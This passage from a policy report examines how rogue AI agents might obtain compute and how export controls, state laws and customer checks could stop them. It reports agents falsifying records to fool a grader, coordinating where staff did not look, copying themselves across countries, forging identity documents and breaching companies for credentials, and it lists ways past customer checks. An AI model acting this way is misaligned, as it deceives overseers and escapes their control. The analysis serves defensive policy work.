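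Paragraph 2 would need some redrafting, because the resolution treats helpers as accomplices in a nonstate actor's crime or as its financiers. If the main actor is a program that cannot commit a crime, helping it has to be an offence in its own right.

Paragraph 3 would transfer best, because it requires controls whether or not anybody has committed an offence. A version for compute would need much more detail than the original. Resolution 1540 could be short because treaties, export control lists and IAEA recommendations already gave some meaning to "appropriate effective" controls. States have not agreed on a list of the models or data centres that need protection against rogue AI. If the Council told them only to take appropriate measures over compute, almost any measure would count as compliance.

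Universal coverage would have some value. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, a chain of copies spread across four countries in less than three hours, so each country would have needed an official who could have a machine switched off that quickly. Resolution 1540's contact points are a precedent, but only 34 of 105 states replied when contacted, which suggests that states find it much easier to name an official than to make sure that official responds.

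The burden on poorer states could be lighter than under Resolution 1540. A country with few data centres might need only a reachable point of contact and the legal power to shut down a machine, while full record-keeping and monitoring would apply to large holders of compute. Monitoring only large holders would miss small rogue deployments, so the power to shut down machines should cover smaller holders too.

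The old complaint about the Security Council legislating would apply differently to compute. The United States and China, where most of the world's compute is, could each veto a resolution. If both supported one, the heaviest duties would fall on their own companies, which is fairer than a rule that mainly burdens others. But the Council struggles to appoint a committee chair, so it is unlikely to agree on such a resolution soon, and national law matters more for now.

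### American rules that already bind AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. The framework must address catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The company must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of these risks. Of the four American measures, this one most clearly requires a firm to deal with unauthorised activity on its own machines.

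SB 53 also avoids the problem of whether a program can be an offender. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight and doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The legal duty falls on the developer, so the model does not have to be a person or to have intended anything.

But the thresholds are high. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. No injuries have been reported from the July 2026 attack. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring can also count, if it happens outside a test designed to elicit the deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's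 agents falsified records, apparently to fool a grader, in a test designed to measure hacking. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that was reportable.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and largely follows California's approach, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company supervises its internal agents as it promised in its framework, whereas the 1540 Committee has no comparable power over states.

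The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds internal monitoring and reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

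| Measure | Legal force | Does it reach unauthorised use of a firm's own compute? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Binding | Yes, through the framework and risk summaries, but many incidents fall below the reporting threshold |
| RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Largely as in California, with faster reports |
| SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | Probably much as in California, with outside audits from 2028 |
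| White House Accord | Voluntary | It could, depending on the standards for internal controls |

The accord is quite close in subject matter to paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540, since it concerns what a company does internally, but it has far less force. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, it is hard to know whether an auditor would look for an agent that uses an approved job for another purpose.

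All three state laws apply to companies because they develop advanced models, not because they hold compute. Nuclear rules apply to whoever holds the material, so a hospital with a dangerous radioactive source has duties even though it did not make the source. A bank that runs somebody else's model on its own servers has no comparable duty under these laws, and neither does a cloud company that develops no frontier models. The accord's six signatories include Nvidia, which makes chips, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which run two of the largest clouds.

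## The Khan network and the policing of suppliers

Nvidia supplies chips that other companies run. In the nuclear trade, governments have worked hard to police suppliers, especially since the network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan came to light in 2003 and 2004. The network had sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Khan's confession helped prompt Resolution 1540.

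### How the network worked

In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium with *gas centrifuges*, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the uranium-235. He copied centrifuge designs and took the copies back to Pakistan, leaving the originals in place, as someone who copies a model's weights does. He also knew which firms made the parts.

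Pakistan could not make all the parts itself, so Khan bought many of them discreetly from European companies through middlemen. According to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, he later used the same network to sell nuclear technology for profit.

The most detailed account of the sales comes from Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). It relies heavily on B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. It also defends the Malaysian factory that made some of the parts, so it is better evidence of where goods were sent than of what the people involved knew.

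Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges to Iran. They went through Dubai on an Iranian company's ship, and an Iranian brought about $3 million in cash in two briefcases. According to RUSI, North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000.

Libya, which approached Khan in 1997, wanted much more. It received uranium gas and a bomb design, and it ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which would need roughly a million parts. Pakistan's second-hand machines could not fill an order that size, so the network had ordinary firms make parts. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that investigators identified about half a dozen workshops, which the network had chosen according to the component it needed. Some suppliers probably guessed the purpose, but others did not, because similar parts are used in oil drilling and water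 treatment equipment.

The best-known workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian factory with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir brought it an order that he said was for the oil and gas industry, and sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to advise on production. Tinner took back each drawing when a part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the drawings from the factory's computer. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, in grades that the police say were not subject to export controls.

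The finished parts left Malaysia in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, all to a trading company in the busy port of Dubai. Anyone checking SCOPE's records would have found a small engineering firm selling aluminium parts to that company, and no deliveries to Libya.

The network's customers were states, while most of its sellers were private individuals and companies. Khan was somewhere in between, since he had run a government laboratory and could supply Pakistani equipment. Safeguards were supposed to detect what the customers did with the goods, but they were not designed to monitor a factory in Malaysia or a shipping agent in Dubai.

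### The seizure of the BBC China

American intelligence was following the fourth shipment. OODA Loop, repeating a press account sourced to American officials, says the CIA had penetrated the factory and that satellites tracked the cargo to Dubai. Somebody there relabelled it "used machinery" and moved it to the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya.

On 4 October 2003 the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. According to one account that RUSI repeats, American and Italian authorities gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and US military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse. The five containers held thousands of centrifuge parts, including 2,208 casings. If each centrifuge needed one casing, there were enough casings for about a fifth of the Libyan plant.

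An ordinary customs inspection would probably have let the crates through. The Malaysian police showed photographs of the parts to the country's nuclear experts, who could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge. The shipment did not include the rotating parts, which are the most distinctive. The authorities had to know about the network before they could identify the parts.

They may also have missed some of the cargo. Tahir told the police that aluminium castings and a dynamo for a Libyan workshop were on the same ship and went on to Libya. He said he sent electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that it arrived too.

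The seizure was most useful as evidence. RUSI says it let the United States and Britain show how much they knew without exposing their informants inside the network, and it strengthened their position in talks with Libya, which gave up its weapons programmes that December. In November the CIA and MI6 briefed the Malaysian police, who opened an investigation and reported to the IAEA. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* describes a later raid in Johannesburg that uncovered another part of the order, a system for operating 1,000 centrifuges.

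Intelligence agencies could risk watching the network for a long time because a centrifuge programme takes years to build. Three shipments had left the Malaysian factory before the one they stopped. Watching a rogue AI in the same way would be much riskier, since it might copy itself in under an hour.

### How governments responded

The United States had started the *Proliferation Security Initiative* on 31 May 2003, four months before the seizure. It is an arrangement to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related goods. States join by endorsing principles that the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* describes as non-binding. They agree to share information about suspect shipments, strengthen their laws and allow searches of their own ships and aircraft. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts 111 states that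 have endorsed it.

The Proliferation Security Initiative's effect is hard to measure, partly because governments keep most operations secret. An American official said in 2008 that there had been "dozens of successful interdictions", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which counts the BBC China among the initiative's successes. But informants and surveillance would probably have led to that seizure without the initiative, and CSIS's *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative* notes that other notable interdictions have happened independently of it. Some important states in Asia and the Arabian peninsula have not joined, according to a scholarly assessment, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*.

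Another response was to control goods that are not on any list. Export control lists set technical limits, and a careful buyer can order something just below them. *Catch-all controls* require a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that they are for a weapons programme. The United States and the European Union had such rules in the 1990s, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added one to its guidelines in 2004. Malaysia, whose law had not covered the SCOPE parts, passed a general law on strategic exports in 2010.

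Catch-all controls still depend on someone knowing what the goods are for. According to the police, SCOPE's managers believed the story about oil and gas. The CIA knew the story was false, but warning the managers might have alerted the network.

The IAEA set up a small unit in 2004 to study covert nuclear trade. Companies can voluntarily tell it about suspicious enquiries, including orders they refused. A refused order may reveal what a weapons programme is short of, and enquiries to several companies can form a pattern that none of them could see alone. But the agency receives only what companies and governments choose to share, and it publishes little about the results.

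Few members of the network were punished severely. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan the day after his televised confession, and a court ended his house arrest in 2009. Malaysia held Tahir without trial and released him in 2008. A Swiss court convicted Urs Tinner, his father and his brother in 2012, but none of them had to go back to prison. A German engineer in South Africa, Gerhard Wisser, received a suspended sentence. According to doc.surf's *Scomi Precision Engineering nuclear scandal*, the United States imposed sanctions on Khan, Tahir and others in January 2009, more than five years after the seizure.

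RUSI reports that no network quite like Khan's has appeared since. Better controls may not be the reason, because few people are ever in a position to sell a complete centrifuge programme. Iran and North Korea kept buying parts for themselves, using much the same methods Khan had used in the 1970s.

### Chips through front companies

Smugglers move AI chips in a very similar way. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the best-documented case of smuggling them involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Supermicro co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The paperwork named this company as the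 final user, but prosecutors say it had many of the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

To satisfy inspectors, the alleged conspirators also filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. Before a US Commerce Department visit in December 2025, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and another man loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummies. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that the alleged conspirators arranged for a "friendly" auditor and forged leases to show that the buyer had space for the machines.

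The broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the manager is still at large. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it. In another case, the supposed buyer was a Florida property firm that had never completed a property deal. In a third, a Houston warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent brand. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

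Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's total and 3 per cent of the world's. The researchers made one estimate from cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from the number and size of dealers in China. The results were fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000. But the 90 per cent range for the combined estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allowed for detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

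Trade statistics support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the gap could come from differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through a third country.

The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports this year. In January the government began to consider licences for sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. In November the government required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for buyers headquartered in the United States.

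Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes another part of the November rule that works much like a catch-all control. Anywhere in the world, sellers need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips. The rule adds up the compute of data centres that are linked to share work, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between sites.

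These rules are meant to limit how much compute China gets. A quota may make sense in a race between countries, but it would barely affect a rogue AI. An agent with 100 H100 chips would be using an amount equal to about 1/6,600 of the smuggled compute alone, by Epoch AI's central estimate.

### Tracking chips to keep them from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the fullest case for treating chips like nuclear material. They define *compute security* as knowing where the most advanced chips are and keeping them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They argue that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used and benchmark scores. They also think rival powers could cooperate, as the United States and Russia did to secure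 nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Sellers would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with good records could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there, and the disposal of old chips would be verified.

Changes to the chips' built-in software would support these checks. A chip could use signal delays to work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. It could also need regular permission to keep working, or connect only to approved chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect these locks to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to be perfect.

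The Supermicro case supports this combination. Dummy servers with transferred serial-number labels can fool inspectors who count boxes and read serial numbers, but they cannot pass an electronic check that only the real chip can answer. An accurate reply from the missing servers would also have shown that they were in China.

The argument about capability is less convincing for a rogue AI, because the correlation with benchmark scores is about making a model more capable, and a rogue AI that already exists has already been trained.

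*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses agents that escape control, including one that spreads copies across data centres and steals money to pay for larger projects. But its remedies for loss of control are separate from compute security and include training models to behave, isolating them from outside networks and monitoring what they do. Chip tracking is meant for human adversaries, so it would be unfair to judge it by whether it could stop every rogue AI.

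### Why an agent on lawful compute escapes these controls

Supplier controls work best against a buyer who needs many unusual parts over a long period. Six years after Libya first approached Khan, it still had no working plant, and much of the equipment had barely been unpacked. Every order, payment and shipment gave somebody a chance to notice. But a rogue AI running on its developer's machines or a customer's account doesn't order chips, and one that rents chips can start with just one.

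| Measure | Against a smuggler | Against an agent on lawful compute |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and resale records | Show who should have the chips | No chips change hands |
| Site visits and cameras | Show that machines are missing | The machines are where they should be |
| Location checks | Can disable chips in the wrong country | The chips stay put, even if the agent copies itself abroad |
| Regular permission to run | Can disable stolen chips | The lawful holder keeps getting permission unless someone intervenes |
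| Approved connections only | Make secret clusters harder to build | May limit how many chips an agent can combine |

The last measure would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from cooperating in July 2026, because their message board did not depend on unusual connections between chips.

Catch-all controls fail for a different reason. They depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer's purpose, and a seller of chips to OpenAI would have correctly believed that the company wanted to train and test AI models. The unauthorised use began long after the sale, and the exporter could not have reported a purpose that nobody had at the time.

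Using informants is the nuclear measure that comes closest to helping. Agencies learned the purpose of the Malaysian parts by infiltrating the network and tracking its plans. The equivalent for AI would be reading what agents write to each other, which OpenAI's staff had the opportunity to do in June but did not.

### Stopping people or states from hosting an agent

A rogue AI might also find people willing to run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that some people in the field think AI systems should be free, and others may hope to profit. Because these hosts would run it knowingly, they would be much more like Khan's customers than like a company that has lost control of its software.

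Even then, controls on chip sales could not prevent a small deployment, which might need only one suitable computer. But a host who wanted to run 50,000 copies of a mid-sized model would need something like 50,000 chips, and probably front companies, warehouses and brokers to get them. Export officials look for purchases of that kind. They could also notice an agent that tried to build its own data centre, because it would need people to sign the lease and unpack the servers.

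The case for limiting supply is strongest with a hostile state. If a government decided to shelter a rogue AI, other countries could not count on that government to switch the machines off. They could still limit how many advanced chips it had and make aging chips harder to replace.

Smuggled chips could also give a rogue AI a refuge, because foreign governments would not know where they were. The owner might hesitate to report a rogue agent if that meant explaining where the machines came from. This is less of a concern in China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese company would have less to hide from its own authorities, who could order it to disconnect the machines.

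Supplier countries could also use their control over chips to influence how other countries regulate lawful data centres. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries with certified rules for advanced AI could import the best chips. The agreement would start with a registry that identifies each chip, then add random audits and later security features on the chips themselves. Belfield's rules mainly concern large training runs, but the same import condition could require importers to monitor their own agents and have a tested way to shut them down. The agreement would do little to bind the United States, which is home to Nvidia and would set the conditions for other countries.

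## Customer checks and payment controls on rented compute

Controls on chip sales barely affect an AI agent that rents its computing power, but the agent still needs an account and a way to pay. Banks have to check who their customers are and where their money comes from, and several researchers want compute providers to make similar checks.

### How an agent could support itself

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the fullest description of an agent that pays its own way. The group includes Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They call an AI system *self-sovereign* if it can obtain and manage the resources it needs to keep running, without continuing human involvement. Such an agent works unsupervised, earns and spends its own money, can move or copy itself between hosts, and changes its methods when conditions change. Qu and colleagues expect agents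 to acquire these abilities in stages:

| Level | What the agent can do | How someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with accounts and compute from a human sponsor | End the program or cancel its passwords |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down its host or its account |
| 3 | Rent new machines and copy itself onto them | Remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Rewrite its own code and strategy | The same, while its tactics keep changing |

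An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries).

Qu and colleagues mention an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the prices that Air and colleagues give, renting one older data-centre chip costs $168 to $336 a week. Those earnings would cover the rent only near the low end of that range, leaving about $32 at most for other costs. Two newer chips would cost $840 to $1,344 a week, more than four times what the agent earned.

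At the third level, the agent's copies survive as a group if they set up new copies faster than others remove them. Suppose each copy opens a new account every eight days on average, and providers close an account after ten. The number of copies then grows by about 2.5 per cent a day and doubles in four weeks. If identity checks block half of new applications, the number instead halves in less than three weeks. Imperfect checks can therefore make a difference, although an agent that earned more could afford to apply more often.

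Qu and colleagues list freelance work, trading and publishing among the ways an agent could earn money. They also warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may find that spam or phishing pays better, even if its developer never intended that.

A self-sovereign agent isn't necessarily a rogue AI. Someone may launch one to make money or as an experiment, and it may do exactly what they wanted. It becomes rogue if it does something they would want to stop, and by then they may have no way to stop it.

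### How close agents are to paying their own way

In 2023, METR thought agents were unlikely to survive and copy themselves on their own in the near future, because they struggled with long tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute later built RepliBench, a set of tests that divides the problem into parts: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or compute, and keeping the copies running. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Сизов, 2026), paying for compute was among the hardest parts. Renting a server required passing identity checks, and the documents agents forged often looked like crude Microsoft Paint drawings.

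Those forgeries are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The same goes for one of the main pieces of evidence that Qu and colleagues gave in April 2026 for doubting that agents could support themselves, a 2.5 per cent success rate on the Remote Labor Index. The index tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. But the index doesn't measure whether an agent could find clients, get paid and make a profit after its running costs. Qu and colleagues say that no good benchmark counts both income and expenses.

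In early 2026, METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments on machines their developers owned. This provides little evidence about whether an agent could earn enough to keep running elsewhere. Air and colleagues point out that a highly capable model that left those machines might also need specialised hardware.

Some agents already manage money. The chatbot Truth Terminal has a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. According to Qu and colleagues, most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, typically the sale of novelty coins, so a change in one platform's rules could ruin them.

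### The attempt to steal model access from Perplexity

An AI agent that can't pay for compute might steal access to it. In autumn 2026, an agent spent two weeks trying to break into the systems of Perplexity, a company that sells AI search and agents. It was looking for login credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from several developers. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes the case based on Perplexity's account.

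The attacker opened a handful of disposable accounts in late October and explored quietly. On 2 November the agent switched to bulk attempts, sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Among other things, it tried to make Perplexity's servers request credentials on its behalf and guessed at more than 3,300 file names in the company's cloud storage. To avoid being blocked, the attacker used more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 relay addresses. Perplexity says every attempt failed. Its agent platform detected the probing and alerted the security team.

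The agent had more success against two other companies. Perplexity learned of those break-ins when it found the attacker's server and read some of the more than 10,000 files that were open to the public there. At one company, the agent found an access token in the history of some code. The token still worked because somebody had deleted it from the code without cancelling it, and the agent used it to take administrator control of a customer's workspace.

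A human operator set the goal, so this was not a rogue AI. It ran on Cairn, an open-source tool for security testing in which agents divide up the work. The agents showed a lot of independence in pursuing the goal. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours. Agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends and later returned to 19 of them with new ideas.

A rogue AI could use the same route, and customer checks would do little against it, because someone using a company's stolen credentials appears to be that company. Amazon would have seen requests from Perplexity, a known customer that pays its bills. However, even a modest identity check would have made it harder to get 40 disposable accounts.

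Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an AI company might be the easiest place to do this. In the interview that Сизов reports, he suggests a model could work out which employees are on holiday and use their access keys.

Stolen access to somebody else's model is also easy to lose. The victim gets the bill, and so has a reason to complain, and the company that sells the model can cancel the key. An agent that runs its own copy of a model on rented chips can't be cut off this way.

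### From proliferation finance to customer checks

Governments already use financial companies to obstruct nuclear procurement, for example through Resolution 1540's rules on financing. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council has listed for their part in proliferation. Since 2020 it has also expected governments and banks to assess how someone might evade those sanctions.

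Payment controls are useful because a bank can refuse a payment without being able to recognise a centrifuge part, but a payment for such a part looks like any other payment for machined aluminium. Lists of blocked names help only after somebody has identified the culprit, and banks could not have stopped Iran from paying Khan's network in cash.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme borrowed from banking. The US government would require cloud companies to verify any customer who uses more than a set amount of compute, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who match high-risk profiles. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and adjust the threshold as training became more efficient. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they could measure a customer's total use without looking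 at its data or code.

They also see an advantage over export controls, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time, while a government can't recall a chip that has left the country. This matters more for a rogue AI than for a foreign company, because cutting off the chip the AI runs on would stop the AI itself.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider an AI agent that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more compute. They write that providers should make sure customers are legitimate legal entities, so that such a system cannot get access. This check would stop an agent that applied in its own name, but not one that applied through a properly registered company.

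*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and other researchers, proposes a wider role for providers. They would secure their systems, keep records, help to enforce the rules, and verify who their customers are, how much compute they use and what type of work they do. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

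According to Egan and Heim, American law in 2023 did not require cloud companies to verify customers before renting them advanced chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 that October called for identity checks on foreign customers and for reports on very large training runs and clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The export rule of November 2026 covers remote use, but only by companies from China and other embargoed countries. Neither that rule nor the new state laws on frontier developers would require a cloud company to check an ordinary American customer who rents eight chips.

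### Why a threshold for training misses a running agent

Eight chips are enough for several copies of a capable model, but they are a tiny amount by the standards of frontier training. Suppose each performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is plausible for an H100 in steady use. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is

8 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²³ operations.

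A threshold meant to catch frontier training might be 10²⁶ operations. The eight chips would need a thousand years to reach it.

| Chips running all year | Operations | Share of a 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10²² | 1/8,000 |
| 8 | 10²³ | 1/1,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/80 |
| 8,000 | 10²⁶ | All of it |

The agent's eight chips would have fallen even further short of the revoked order's threshold for clusters, which was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The export rule's threshold is lower, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, but that is still 95 times as many chips as the agent's eight.

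Egan and Heim say their scheme covers the development of AI systems, not large-scale use of finished models. The software that recognises training also doesn't help against an agent that only runs a model, and the agent's workload might look like a customer-service chatbot's.

Catching an agent that rents a single chip for a month would require a much lower threshold, about 10²¹ operations. One newer chip costs roughly $1,800 to $2,900 a month at the prices Air and colleagues give, so the rule would apply to students, small firms and anyone else with a few thousand dollars to spend. A scheme designed for a few dozen large developers would have to process a very large number of ordinary customers.

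Dropping the threshold may be simpler. Ansari cites a RAND analysis which found that customer checks do not depend on a compute threshold. A provider could do a light check on everyone who rents AI chips, much like the checks many countries have for mobile phone contracts, and a stricter one on those who rent a lot. The light check would be easy to pass, but it would attach a name to each machine, which would be very useful to anyone who later had to find out who was responsible for it.

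Providers could still learn from rental volume if they tracked changes as well as totals. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated renting. An account that starts with one chip and repeatedly rents more as soon as it receives money would be worth asking about, even if it never came near a training threshold. A group of new accounts that install the same software would be too. However, many legitimate businesses also add machines automatically when demand rises.

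### Ways around the checks

The simplest way around an identity check is a *straw customer*, a person or company that rents on someone else's behalf. The passport shown is real, and the person showing it may not know who is paying. An AI agent could hire someone to do this. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a site where agents can already pay people to do physical tasks.

Banks deal with straw customers by asking who ultimately owns and benefits from an account. Some legal scholars think an American limited liability company could keep operating without any human owner. If so, an AI agent applying for compute through such a company could not truthfully name an owner, and the provider could refuse it for that reason. But the agent could lie, and the provider would then have to investigate, which costs far more than copying a passport.

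A rogue AI could also split its work between accounts. Each provider sees only its own customers, so ten accounts at ten companies look like ten small users. Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with each other and with the government to prevent this, and they ask for guidance on how to share information without breaking antitrust law. A shared register of everyone who rents compute would work better than separate records, but anyone who could read or hack it would learn which companies were expanding and who was working on what.

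Cryptocurrency payments don't need a bank, and controlling a wallet requires only its secret key, not a verified identity. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that today's agents ultimately depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys, and treats this as a limitation that new financial infrastructure should remove. But that dependence is one of the few useful controls for keeping compute from a rogue AI. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that because cryptocurrency is easy to exchange for goods and services, an agent that can acquire it can in effect acquire resources, including compute.

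Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could freeze or seize an agent's funds, but they also observe that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level. Seizure would therefore work mainly when the money passed through an exchange or another company that obeys court orders. Compute providers could accept cryptocurrency only from such companies, though this would somewhat disadvantage customers in countries where ordinary banking works badly.

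*Decentralised chip markets*, which match people who have spare chips with people who want to rent them, are harder to regulate because there may be no single company that both signs the contract and runs the machine. A government could require the marketplace's operator, if there is one, or each chip owner to check customers. The second option would extend that duty to everyone who rents out a gaming computer. These markets are less suitable for the largest models, which need many chips with fast connections, but they could still serve an agent that can run on one or two chips.

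An agent could also rent from a provider in a country without such rules. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would need international support in the long run, although the American share of the cloud market would give it a strong start.

How much privacy customers lose depends on what the checks are for. Counting chip-hours requires no new information about a customer, because the provider already counts them for billing. Finding an agent that only runs a model would probably require looking at what the machine was doing or whom it was contacting, which would be a serious intrusion for a hospital or a law firm. Even basic identity checks require providers to store documents that are valuable to thieves, and they may exclude people who have good reasons to hide their names from a government.

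Screening mistakes would add to the cost. If a provider had 100,000 customers, ten of them rogue agents, and its screening classified 95 per cent of each group correctly, it would flag nine or ten agents and about 5,000 innocent customers. Only about one in 500 flagged accounts would belong to an agent, and human reviewers would need some other way to tell the agents from the innocent customers.

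Providers will not bear these costs willingly, because they profit from any agent that pays on time. Banks have much the same conflict of interest, which is why governments impose heavy fines on banks that fail to check their customers.

### Whether to ban agents that nobody owns

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable and that a complete ban would be a mistake. He expects some to escape and people to release others on purpose, and he says he has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to do so. He thinks not all of these agents will be rogue and some may do useful, lawful work. He argues that a complete ban would take away their chance to earn money honestly and give them more reason to turn to crime. He compares this to the war on drugs, which made many of the drug trade's problems worse.

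Ball wants agents to be traceable instead. An agent that works for someone should carry an identifier that leads back to that person, and an agent without an owner should have a permanent identifier of its own. Businesses could then refuse to deal with agents that broke the law, and authorities could freeze those agents' assets, while law-abiding agents went on trading. He would restrict ownerless agents' access to things such as property purchases and heavy machinery.

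He has not settled whether the identifier should belong to a single running copy or to a whole family of models. With a family identifier, businesses could reject every copy of a model once its copies had committed enough crimes. This kind of collective punishment makes some sense because copies share the same weights and probably the same faults. But it would also hurt every company that used the model lawfully, unless the penalty applied only to copies without an owner.

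Ball wants people to remain free to speak anonymously online, but does not think anyone should be able to rent large amounts of compute anonymously. He admits that nobody is close to building the identity system he describes, and he doubts the US government could lead the work.

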